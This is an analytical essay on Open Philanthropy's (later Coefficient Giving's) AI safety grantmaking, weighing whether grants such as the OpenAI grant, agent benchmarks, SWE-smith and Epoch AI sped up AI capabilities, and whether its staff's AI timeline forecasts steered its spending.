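The effect on recruitment could be larger. The same defender guessed that people worried about AI risk who went to work at OpenAI had together brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years. He thought others would give a lower estimate, and that most of these employees would have joined anyway. If they brought advanced AI forward by one year and the grant's endorsement was responsible for 2% of that, the endorsement brought it forward by about a week, several times the effect of the money. Hoffman was therefore probably right to worry more about the endorsement than the money, even though his 3% figure was far too low.

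All these inputs are guesses. Someone who thinks a lost year adds ten percentage points to the risk would make the added risk per day ten times larger, and someone who thinks safety work advances mainly by studying powerful models may put it close to zero. But a funder could have made a table like this in 2017, and it would have shown that the case for the grant depended on what Karnofsky could change at OpenAI.

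### Who should answer for the grant?

In 2024 a forum writer argued that nobody involved in recommending the grant should make decisions about AI safety again. The writer thought it had been obvious that a laboratory with so much to gain would eventually put progress ahead of safety, and believed that decision-makers who face no consequences have little reason to be careful.

Several people objected that if leaders lose their jobs when a visible bet fails, they will avoid such bets, and nobody will notice the good opportunities they pass up. One commenter suggested treating grants that wasted money more leniently than grants that did foreseeable harm. That fits Karnofsky's own call for extra caution where a misguided project could do serious damage.

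Another commenter would judge leaders by how they treated disagreement. On this view, a funder that admits a decision is close and listens to its critics deserves more forgiveness than one that tells them to trust it. By that standard, Open Philanthropy has a mixed record. It disclosed the awkward relationships and admitted that it might come to disagree with OpenAI, but it kept most of its case for the grant private, so critics couldn't properly challenge it.

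A third proposal was a review that looks for causes without assigning blame, as engineers do after a system fails, so that people might admit mistakes more freely. Someone replied that such reviews work inside a company because the managers who order them have authority over everyone involved, and asked who people like Karnofsky were accountable to. Moskovitz and Tuna could order a review, but they paid for the grant and Moskovitz has publicly defended it. They could still ask an outsider to interview the former directors in confidence, answer the questions Open Philanthropy set in 2017, and publish whatever OpenAI's confidentiality rules allow.

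## Other grants accused of speeding up AI development

Critics have also claimed that several later AI safety grants brought dangerous AI closer. This is a more serious charge than wasting money, because in the simple case for hits-based giving a failed grant is worth zero, and a grant that speeds up dangerous AI is worth less than that.

Karnofsky's risky $1 million grant has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths, so its expected value is 500 deaths prevented. If it also had a 2% chance of causing 50,000 deaths, its expected value would be 500 deaths caused, (0.1 × 5,000) − (0.02 × 50,000), even though it would be five times as likely to succeed as to do harm. A 1% chance of causing 50,000 deaths would cancel the whole expected benefit, as would a 0.1% chance of causing 500,000. Because the safe grant is certain to prevent 500 deaths, any chance of harm would give the risky grant the lower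 expected value.

Grantmakers can't reliably tell a 0.1% chance of serious harm from a 1% chance, and they would be slow to learn this from experience. If each of 100 grants had a 1% chance of doing serious harm, there would still be a 37% chance that none of them did any. Even if a grant did bring advanced AI forward by a week, nobody could observe the difference. But the size of the harm matters as much as its probability, and a grant that speeds up AI by an hour probably does very little damage.

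### Graduates who join AI companies

Some people who train as AI safety researchers go on to do capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful. MATS, which Coefficient counts among its successes, asked about this in its 2024 alumni survey. One of the 72 respondents (1.4%) reported working on capabilities. MATS first reported 7%, then corrected the figure, partly because two of the people it had counted finished the programme too late to belong in the survey. Two more alumni who worked on capabilities responded too late to be included in the statistics, and counting them would raise the share to 4.1%.

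MATS described the jobs of three alumni who chose this answer. Two worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns general abilities from huge amounts of data, though one of them also worked on alignment. The third worked at an incubator on start-ups meant to improve AI safety. These numbers are small, but more than half of the alumni didn't reply, and someone who has left safety for pretraining may be less keen to answer a safety programme's survey.

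A reviewer later estimated that 4.5% of about 650 people from nine fellowships, including MATS, worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. The reviewer worked quickly, using AI tools and personal judgement, and considered the results only a rough guide. By early 2026, MATS had trained 446 fellows and reported that about 80% of its alumni worked directly in AI safety or security. If the 4.5% estimate held for MATS, about 20 of its fellows would be in non-safety jobs at leading companies, compared with roughly 360 in safety or security. The programme would be harmful overall only if each of the 20 did about 18 times as much harm as each safety or security worker did good. That seems unlikely, since companies that pay so well could probably have filled most of those jobs anyway.

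Critics who distrust AI companies would reject this calculation, because the 360 include people on the companies' safety teams. In his letter for Coefficient Giving, Berger wrote that former MATS fellows make up a significant share of the safety teams at some of the largest AI companies and public bodies. He meant this as praise, but a critic could reply that such staff help a company sell its products and give it a better reputation than it deserves.

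Defenders answer that companies will build these systems anyway, so it is better if some of their employees understand the dangers. One defender of the OpenAI grant guessed that such employees had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years. He still thought their presence at OpenAI was probably good on balance, because of their influence and their safety research, but he gave no estimate of the benefit. One MATS graduate, who would probably not have gone into technical research without the programme, was less than 70% confident that the change was for the better.

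### Benchmarks that developers can aim at

A benchmark is a set of tasks for comparing AI systems. In November 2023, Open Philanthropy invited proposals for benchmarks of AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps using tools such as a web browser. It had granted $25 million when it closed the call in July 2024. Experts disagreed about whether agents would soon outperform human professionals at nearly everything, and most existing benchmarks tested only whether a chatbot could answer self-contained questions. Open Philanthropy wanted realistic tasks with serious consequences, on which scores would rise gradually as systems improved.

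Realism and partial credit also make a benchmark useful to developers. A company building an AI engineer can learn a lot from such a test and keep adjusting its system until the score rises.

Ajeya Cotra, who led the call, acknowledged this risk in *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs*, writing that better measurements might help researchers improve their systems faster, or reveal commercial uses and attract investment. She told the people she surveyed that she expected the work "to shorten timelines to superhuman AI". But she thought it would do more good by alerting people if such systems were close, and by allowing precautions that take effect when AI reaches a given level of ability.

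Cotra asked 47 relatively senior people who worked on AI risk whether the project would do more good than harm, to avoid acting on her own overoptimism (the unilateralist's curse). Of the 30 who replied, 25 were positive or leaned positive, four had no idea and one leaned negative. Even if all 17 who didn't reply had been opposed, a slim majority of the 47 would have been in favour.

This was a much better check than Open Philanthropy published for the OpenAI grant, but not all the respondents were independent. They included Muehlhauser from Open Philanthropy, Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan, and Cotra's husband, Paul Christiano, who ran the centre where METR began. Cotra disclosed the marriage and made METR, then part of that centre, ineligible for the call. The respondents also judged a general plan before Open Philanthropy had chosen the grantees. Habryka leaned in favour, but said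 it depended heavily on what the money paid for. He thought small training runs costing less than about $1 million were probably fine, but a $5 million run to train leading models on many game environments would be bad.

Open Philanthropy excluded proposals that mainly aimed to design better agents. Its staff expected grantees to build some agents to test their benchmarks, but to spend most of their effort on measurement. The staff also suggested that researchers could reduce the risk in some cases by keeping a benchmark private.

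Testing agents was hard to keep separate from building them, because the people best able to test agents often build them too. Open Philanthropy's *Carnegie Mellon University Benchmark for Web-Based Tasks* records a grant of $547,452 for research led by Graham Neubig, who also co-founded a company that makes a coding agent. Open Philanthropy supported *TheAgentCompany* (2024), a simulated software company with 175 tasks for agents. Most of its tests used an agent from Neubig's company, and the best model completed about 30% of the tasks.

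The models did better at software engineering than at administration and finance, which many people would find easier. The researchers suspected this was partly because well-known coding benchmarks had led developers to focus on coding, though they also mentioned the large supply of public code for training. If they were right about the benchmarks, a popular test of office work could lead developers to work on automating it.

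### From testing agents to training them

Developers can also train agents on the kind of tasks that benchmarks use. A coding task usually comes with a program that checks the agent's solution, and the developer can reward the agent each time its solution passes. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) describes a major recent shift from benchmarks used only for evaluation to environments built for training.

Open Philanthropy paid for some of this training material. *SWE-smith* (2025) introduced 50,000 tasks for training coding agents. The researchers created them largely by having a language model introduce bugs into working software. A model trained on examples from these tasks solved 40.2% of the problems in a widely used coding benchmark. The paper's acknowledgments list Open Philanthropy and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz among the funders.

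They don't identify the grant. It may be the $1,045,620 that Open Philanthropy's *Princeton University Software Engineering LLM Benchmark* records for a project led by Karthik Narasimhan, whom the SWE-smith researchers thanked for discussions. Whichever grant it was, a large training set for coding agents is capabilities work, and this is the clearest documented case of an AI safety funder paying for such work.

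A second case is less certain. Open Philanthropy's *University of California Berkeley Software Engineering Benchmark* describes a $739,866 gift to Koushik Sen's team, which planned to use its own method for turning code repositories into test environments. Sen also worked on R2E-Gym, a related training set, and Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used R2E data to train coding agents. The gift was for a benchmark, so it may not have paid for the training data, but the same team could produce both with similar methods.

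The best defence is that this progress would have come anyway. Another group had released a rival training set, SWE-Gym, four months before SWE-smith. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) trained the same model on each, and SWE-smith gave slightly worse results despite being much larger. AI companies also make their own training tasks. In *SWE-Universe* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team described a method for building them on a far larger scale. The team applied it to its flagship model, which then scored 75.3% on the benchmark where SWE-smith's model had scored 40.2%.

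This is good evidence that SWE-smith sped up AI very little. But it doesn't make the grant a good use of safety money, because if the data made no difference, Open Philanthropy paid for something the field didn't need.

### What governments get from the benchmarks

The benchmark programme as a whole has a stronger defence. By early 2025, according to Open Philanthropy, the US and UK governments, OpenAI and Anthropic were using some of the benchmarks to help measure whether AI could assist with cyberattacks or with creating pandemics. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University LLM Cyberoffense Benchmark* describes one of its larger grants in this area, $2,937,000 to Stanford for a test of AI agents' hacking abilities.

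Regulators need such tests if their rules depend on what a model can do. Open Philanthropy's *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance* gives the example of "if-then commitments", in which a company promises to take a step such as pausing training if its model shows a certain dangerous ability. Without a reliable test, nobody could tell when the company had to act. Testing also gives governments information that they would otherwise have to rely on companies for. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, for example, found that AI models could complete apprentice-level hacking tasks 50% of the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024.

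However, knowing about a danger reduces it only if somebody responds. Soares, MIRI's president, answered "no idea" in Cotra's survey because he feared that tests would create a false sense of security and saw no workable plan for what to do when a model failed one. Berger's account of 2024 partly supports the second worry, since he described that year's progress on AI policy as disappointing even as new models rapidly made benchmarks obsolete. The tests may still prove valuable when governments are readier to act, but developers can use them immediately.

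### Epoch AI and Mechanize

Epoch AI measures and forecasts AI progress. When it launched in 2022, Epoch said its purpose was to support AI strategy and improve forecasts of when AI would transform society. It worked closely with Open Philanthropy, which later funded it and praised its work. In April 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's seven founders, left with two colleagues, Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil, to start Mechanize. Their company planned to build simulated workplaces, benchmarks and training data, with the eventual aim of automating all work.

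Some people in AI safety saw the founding of Mechanize as a betrayal. One critic accused the founders of "basically taking openphil money to develop a startup idea", but the accusation became much weaker when someone asked for evidence. A person defending the accusation said that Open Philanthropy had not knowingly funded Mechanize, and could find no proof that the founders had worked directly on automating jobs while at Epoch. They had studied the likely economic effects of automation there, a normal subject for a forecasting group.

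Fortune reported that Epoch did not immediately comment. Besiroglu argued that automation would bring explosive economic growth and could raise wages by making people more valuable in jobs that AI couldn't do. Even if wages fell, he said, people would have income from rents, dividends and government welfare. These are responses to worries about employment, not to the charge that Mechanize would bring dangerous AI closer.

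One commenter noted that Barnett had been very open about his unusual views, so Open Philanthropy could have looked into them if it was worried about the opinions of Epoch's staff. Another pointed out that a forecasting group can't do its job well if it hires only people who expect advanced AI soon. One of Mechanize's founders thought AI that could match people at most things was 30 to 40 years away. If Open Philanthropy had insisted that Epoch's researchers share its concerns, it would have had less reason to trust their forecasts.

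The grants gave the founders salaries, colleagues and a reputation, which presumably helped them to start Mechanize. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how much the company has sped up AI. Large developers were already building training environments, which suggests that one more supplier made a small difference.

One critic complained that the founders avoided moral responsibility by claiming that the course of technology was already determined. The criticism is fair if the founders meant that nobody's choices matter, since almost anyone who helps to build dangerous AI could use that excuse. But a funder still has to ask how much its own grant changed, and often it will have changed very little.

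### Safety techniques that improve products

Some safety research may speed up AI development because it succeeds. A well-known example is training from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give answers more like the ones people prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017, and OpenAI later used the technique to train ChatGPT. The training made the model better at following instructions and more likely to refuse some dangerous requests, and both changes helped make ChatGPT popular.

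Open Philanthropy's main connection to this work is its grant to OpenAI. That grant was general support, so nobody can trace any particular part of the money to the technique. OpenAI also had an obvious commercial reason to want a model that did what customers asked.

Interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, raises a similar problem. Researchers hope it will expose hidden dangers, but understanding a model better could also help engineers improve it. In Cotra's survey, Habryka guessed that general interpretability research did more good than harm, but he was less sure of this than he was about the benchmarks. Open Philanthropy has funded interpretability for years, so a type of grant it was already making worried him more than the benchmark grants the survey asked about.

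The overlap between safety and capabilities research may grow. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Kidd said he saw the field's main strategy as building AI systems that speed up alignment research more than capabilities research. He acknowledged that a strong camp expects this to fail because they think an AI system good enough to help would already be dangerous. A grant for this work could be a huge hit, but an AI system that is good at alignment research might also be good at making its successors more powerful.

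Berger gives some reason to worry less about speed. He wrote that Coefficient expanded its technical grants in 2025 partly because better AI systems had made practical safety research easier. If safety researchers learn most from powerful models, getting those models earlier lets the research happen earlier too, but it doesn't necessarily give researchers more time to finish before the danger arrives.

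### What a speed-up would cost

A rough calculation shows how much acceleration would make the benchmark programme a mistake. At the price of $54,000 per micro-doom used for the OpenAI grant, $25 million spent elsewhere would avert about 460 micro-dooms. If the benchmarks did the same amount of good, and each day of lost preparation adds 27 micro-dooms, as before, a speed-up of 17 days would cancel the whole benefit. If lost time is ten times as dangerous, less than two days would be enough.

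Seventeen days is a lot for a few benchmarks among the hundreds that developers can use, and the evidence on SWE-smith suggests that its real effect was much smaller. Two days is harder to rule out, because a benchmark can change what a whole industry works on, so its effect could be far larger than its budget suggests. None of the evidence directly shows how many days any of these grants gained or lost.

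Cotra's survey is still the best public example of an AI safety funder checking for this kind of harm before making grants. But it covered a whole programme, and the public pages for the Princeton, Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford grants list the amount, recipient and purpose but include no assessment of whether each project might speed up AI. Grantmakers are supposed to ask what could go wrong with every grant, so Coefficient may have written assessments that it hasn't published.

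For grants like these, a funder could record who might use the results to build more powerful AI and whether the grantee will keep the test tasks private. Two years later, it could search for companies that had trained models on the results. Developers often name their training data in public papers, so this would take a few hours per grant. It would give the funder some feedback on harms it otherwise has to guess at.

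## Did one set of forecasts steer the money?

The damage from speeding up AI depends on how much time people have left to prepare, so an AI safety funder needs to estimate roughly when dangerous AI will arrive. Several of Open Philanthropy's staff published forecasts, which can now be partly checked against events.

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, published in December 2025, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that bad forecasts had governed Open Philanthropy's grants. He thought two beliefs had controlled the money before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022: that human-level AI was about 30 years away, and that the chance of it ruining humanity was about 10% or less. He invited people with inside knowledge to prove him wrong. He wanted evidence that people who expected AI sooner, or feared it more, had controlled substantial funding, or that Open Philanthropy had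 put its reputation behind their views. He said it would not be enough to show that staff had been free to disagree.

Yudkowsky had a stake in the matter because MIRI had sought Open Philanthropy's money. He recalled staff telling him in person that two reports, by Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, represented the funder's outlook, and that MIRI should address the reports' premises if it wanted grants.

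### The two reports

In 2020 Cotra tried to forecast when AI would transform the world economy by comparing AI systems with living things. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020, how quickly better methods would reduce that amount, and how quickly the amount that developers could afford would grow. The forecast date is when developers can afford what they need. Her estimates of the computation needed, as a commenter in the LessWrong version of the thread quoted them, varied enormously with the comparison she used:

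| Starting point for the comparison | Operations needed in 2020 | Time for better methods to halve this |
|---|---|---|
| What one person's brain does while growing up | 10²⁸ | 3.5 years |
| A brain-like network that gets quick feedback | 10³¹ | 3 years |
| A network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 3 years |
| A brain-like network that waits longer for feedback | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 years |
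| A brain-like network that waits a very long time | 10³⁸ | 2 years |
| What all animal brains did over the course of evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2 years |

Suppose a developer can afford 10²⁵ operations today, and the gap between what it can afford and what it needs shrinks twentyfold every three years. It will close the gap in about 14 years if it needs 10³¹ operations, and in about 30 if it needs 10³⁸. The forecast therefore depends heavily on how much weight the forecaster gives each comparison. Cotra's median was about 2050. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who admired her method, put his own numbers into her spreadsheet and got about 2030.

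Yudkowsky thought this showed that people were choosing numbers to match a date they already believed. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his mind about the date. Even if Kokotajlo is right, a funder that used Cotra's median was relying more on her judgement about the weights than on the biology.

Carlsmith's report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, broke the path to catastrophe into six steps, such as developers building AI systems that seek power and people failing to stop them. He estimated the chance of each step given the ones before it and multiplied them, which gave about 5% by 2070. Yudkowsky called this a "Multiple Stage Fallacy," meaning that a long chain of moderate probabilities makes almost anything look unlikely. Six steps at 60% each give about 5%, while six at 80% give 26%, so a little too much doubt at each step makes the total much too low,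 though splitting up a prediction isn't always a mistake. Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10% in 2022.

### What the people in charge believed

One of the most detailed replies probably came from Rohin Shah, the researcher who had once reviewed an anonymous grant for the LTFF. The commenter mentioned working at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley group that Open Philanthropy funded, and giving an interview in 2019. Both details match AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019). The commenter, who had some non-public knowledge of Open Philanthropy, agreed that roughly 30 years and 10% was a reasonable summary of its beliefs around 2020, although it left out a lot of disagreement among the staff.

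Karnofsky, who oversaw the AI work from 2016 to 2022, confirmed much of the charge about dates. In 2021 he gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2036 and a 50% chance by 2060. He expected it even later than Cotra did, which fits Yudkowsky's recollection that leaders who disagreed with Cotra mostly favoured later dates.

The evidence for Yudkowsky's claim about the danger is weaker. In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT, Karnofsky wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover under 10% or over 90%. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Muehlhauser, who led the AI governance grants, wrote that since 2010 he had thought, on his own reasoning alone, that superintelligence built under anything like current conditions would probably kill or severely disempower everyone. His overall view, which gave weight to other people's opinions, was less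 certain. So at least one person with considerable influence over the money seems to have held a view that Yudkowsky thought had no power there, though Muehlhauser was describing his past beliefs from memory.

### Whether the forecasts decided the grants

Shah accepted Yudkowsky's two figures but doubted that they had much affected grants for technical research. People usually want to plan for the futures they can most easily influence, which tend to be those where AI arrives soon and is dangerous.

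Suppose a funder thinks dangerous AI has a 20% chance of arriving within 15 years. A project aimed at an early arrival would do 6 units of good if AI did arrive early, because few other people would have had time to do the work. A project aimed at a later arrival would do 1 unit of good if AI arrived late. The first project has the higher expected value, 1.2 (0.2 × 6) against 0.8 (0.8 × 1), even though the funder thinks an early arrival is unlikely. If the chance were 50%, the funder would choose the same project, but its expected value would rise to 3.

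The forecast may therefore have had little effect on which AI projects Open Philanthropy chose but a large effect on how much it spent on AI and how fast. Shah's argument covers only the choice of projects. He also said he did not know whether the funder had been unwilling to pay for work that warned the public.

A commenter named Buck, presumably Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, went further than Shah. He believed most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money had gone to work aimed at earlier and more dangerous AI than Yudkowsky's two figures implied. He pointed out that in 2016 Karnofsky had cited at least a 10% chance of such AI within 20 years as an important reason for giving the cause high priority. This is good evidence that the possibility of early AI shaped the programme. But it also suggests that its size depended on a forecast, since someone who reasoned the same way from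 a 30% chance would presumably have wanted to spend more. Buck gave no figures for where the money went, and Redwood depends heavily on the funder he was defending. Coefficient Giving said in 2026 that its staff had recently recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years.

Karnofsky argued that people can make good decisions from mediocre predictions. He compared himself to a trader, who needs to know whether to buy a share and how to limit the risk but doesn't need a full forecast of its price. Between 2016 and 2022 he spent significant time asking what Open Philanthropy should do if only ten, five or three years remained. He also thought following the people who expected AI soonest would often have made things worse, because many of them wanted less policy work and it was common to treat the amount of money given away as a goal in itself.

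He is right that a bad forecast doesn't prove that the grants were bad. But if mistaken forecasts don't count against a funder's decisions, critics need another way to judge those decisions, or the policy becomes even harder to prove wrong. Karnofsky's planning exercises for short deadlines could provide one. If he published what they recommended in 2019, for example, outsiders could see how much of it Open Philanthropy later funded. His reply didn't list the recommendations.

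An early grant to MIRI suggests that forecasts were not the only influence on funding. According to one commenter, Open Philanthropy wrote in its published reasons for the grant that it could have given anywhere from $500,000 to $1.5 million, and that it chose the lowest figure because of the signal a larger grant would send. If so, concern about appearances reduced the grant by up to $1 million.

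Yudkowsky did not accept Shlegeris's evidence. He compared Open Philanthropy to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship who announces a 10% chance of sinking within a week while someone else is trying to fill the lifeboats. He also thought that when funders treat disaster as a remote possibility, the papers they pay for tend to do more harm than good, but he gave no estimate of the harm. Shlegeris asked whether this meant that his evidence had no bearing on the claim Yudkowsky had asked people to contradict. This was a fair question, because Yudkowsky had asked who controlled the money and was now disputing the value of the work it funded.

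### Views that staff kept to themselves

Grantees may also have adopted the funder's opinions to please it. Shah said that Open Philanthropy worked hard to prevent this. While he was at the Berkeley centre, he asked an Open Philanthropy staff member for their view on a question, and they declined to answer because they didn't want grantees to fit their work to the funder's beliefs. He found this frustrating and argued that his colleagues had strong opinions of their own.

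This is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's memory of staff telling MIRI which premises to address, although different employees may have behaved differently. Silence also weakens accountability, because a grantee can't correct a mistaken belief that the funder won't reveal. And silence could not stop people from reading Cotra's report. Shah thought some communities deferred to Open Philanthropy a great deal, mostly because they respected its thinking and less because of its money. He saw similar deference to Yudkowsky among rationalists.

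Another commenter remembered a private talk in 2018 hosted by about two people close to Open Philanthropy. The hosts wanted to take the early arrival of advanced AI seriously, but they insisted on confidentiality because they feared that speaking openly would convince others that AI was important to get involved in but not that it was dangerous. That fear is reasonable, but the confidentiality meant that a critic who read only the public forecasts could have misjudged what the funder's advisers believed.

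Someone suggested that people in this position write down their beliefs and publish a hash of the document, which is a short code computed from its text. The hash doesn't reveal the document, but anyone who sees the document later can check that the two match. A funder could publish a hash of its forecasts each year and release the forecasts when they were no longer sensitive. This would cost almost nothing and make disputes like this one depend less on people's memories.

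The best documentary evidence of dissent is a report by Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy, who modelled how AI might speed up its own development and reached shorter timelines than Cotra had. It came out two months after ChatGPT, but someone who had helped to build the model said that a working version existed by December 2021 and that Davidson spent the next year testing it and responding to comments. This shows that well before ChatGPT, Open Philanthropy was paying for research that contradicted its earlier forecast, though not that the research had changed any grants by then.

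### Could the funder have known better?

Nobody can yet say exactly how wrong the 2050 forecast was. Cotra was predicting AI that could make the world economy grow by 20% to 30% a year, a much higher bar than matching people at most tasks. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, still expected that in about 2045. But Karnofsky now thinks transformative AI will more likely than not arrive by about 2031, and acknowledges that his old timelines may have been bad, depending on how foreseeable the change was.

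Open Philanthropy did better than many professional forecasters. In 2020 Cotra predicted that someone would spend $1 billion to train a single AI system in 2025. Two years later, according to a commenter, a group of superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, expected the most expensive training run of 2024 to cost only $35 million. Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) credits Cotra with predicting the AI boom and recognising that larger training runs would drive it.

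But better forecasts existed close by. In a reply to Yudkowsky on the Effective Altruism Forum, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord described a 2017 exercise he ran with researchers at the university's Future of Humanity Institute. Eight people separately drew curves showing when they expected human-level AI. Their median dates were 2024, 2032, 2034 (three times), 2035, 2054 and 2079. Another Oxford philosopher, William MacAskill, recalled that close advisers to Open Philanthropy's staff then expected human-level AI in 10 to 20 years.

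Karnofsky said in his defence that very few people had made equally specific forecasts that now look more accurate. That may be true of public forecasts, but Ord's exercise was specific, and most of its results look more accurate than 2060. Open Philanthropy may never have seen Ord's curves, but its staff evidently knew people who expected AI much sooner than they did.

### What changed after Berger's admission

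In March 2026, Berger wrote in his letter for Coefficient Giving that people who expected human-level AI soon had made much more accurate predictions than he had. For several years, he had on some level expected progress to slow, and it had not. He had spent most of his career there on global health and had initially doubted that the AI work was as important as his colleagues believed. His admission is therefore stronger evidence about the organisation's leader in 2026 than about the people who chose its AI grants in 2020.

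Coefficient had already begun to respond. In 2025 Claire Zabel, a senior member of its staff, started a team to work out what it should do if transformative AI arrived within a few years. Berger still wanted Coefficient to spread its bets across many possible futures, and he warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026 because some teams would concentrate on creating new organisations. Giving still rose dramatically, from $168 million committed to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 to an expected total of more than $1 billion in 2026. Most of the grants over $20 million that Coefficient had ever made to reduce global catastrophic risks date from 2026.

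Coefficient's first stated reason for moving faster was shorter AI timelines, alongside the prospect of many new donors. This is the clearest evidence that forecasts matter to funding. When the forecasts changed, the budget grew several times over and the investigations got shorter.

Cotra shortened her own forecast within two years, to about 2040 according to the blogger Scott Alexander, which also counts against the charge that nothing could change the funder's mind. The largest increases in spending came three or four years after that. Some of the delay had other causes, since Berger says a lack of talent and clear strategy held back the early grants. But a funder that expected AI sooner would have had more reason to train people and start organisations itself.

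Those years could matter because programmes take time to grow. MATS took six or seven years to go from its first grant to cohorts of about 100. A programme that began in 2026 and grew at the same pace would reach that size in 2032 or 2033, by which time Karnofsky thinks transformative AI will probably already have arrived. New programmes can grow faster now that more money and experienced staff are available, but they can't recover all of the lost time.

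### When most of the money follows one forecast

A mistaken forecast does more damage when one funder holds most of the money. Suppose Ord's eight forecasters had each controlled an eighth of Open Philanthropy's AI budget in 2017. Six would have planned for human-level AI by 2035 or earlier, and the other two would have saved more for later. The field would have been partly prepared whether human-level AI came early or late.

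Variety would also have protected it from the opposite mistake. MacAskill remembered leading researchers arguing in 2017 that human-level AI was about five years away. He thought they had been right about how AI would progress but had put the date much too early. A dominant funder that believed them might have spent nearly everything by 2022, before much of today's safety research was possible.

Coefficient could now make that mistake. Berger himself noted that expecting a trend to continue because it has continued so far is how financial bubbles form. The organisation has some protection because only Zabel's team is devoted to short timelines and Coefficient believes most of its work would be worth doing even if AI took much longer.

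New donors will spread the risk only if they form their own opinions. A Coefficient manager wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, the organisation's May 2026 appeal for applicants, that it was advising dozens of other AI safety funders, some with billions to give. If they all take their timelines from Coefficient, a mistake in those timelines could still misdirect most of the field's money.

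Cotra, Carlsmith and Davidson all left Coefficient in 2025. Berger said Coefficient increasingly needed researchers who could turn work like theirs into plans for grants, and that it might rebuild its own research team. Forecasters elsewhere may find it easier to contradict the funder, at least if they don't need its money.
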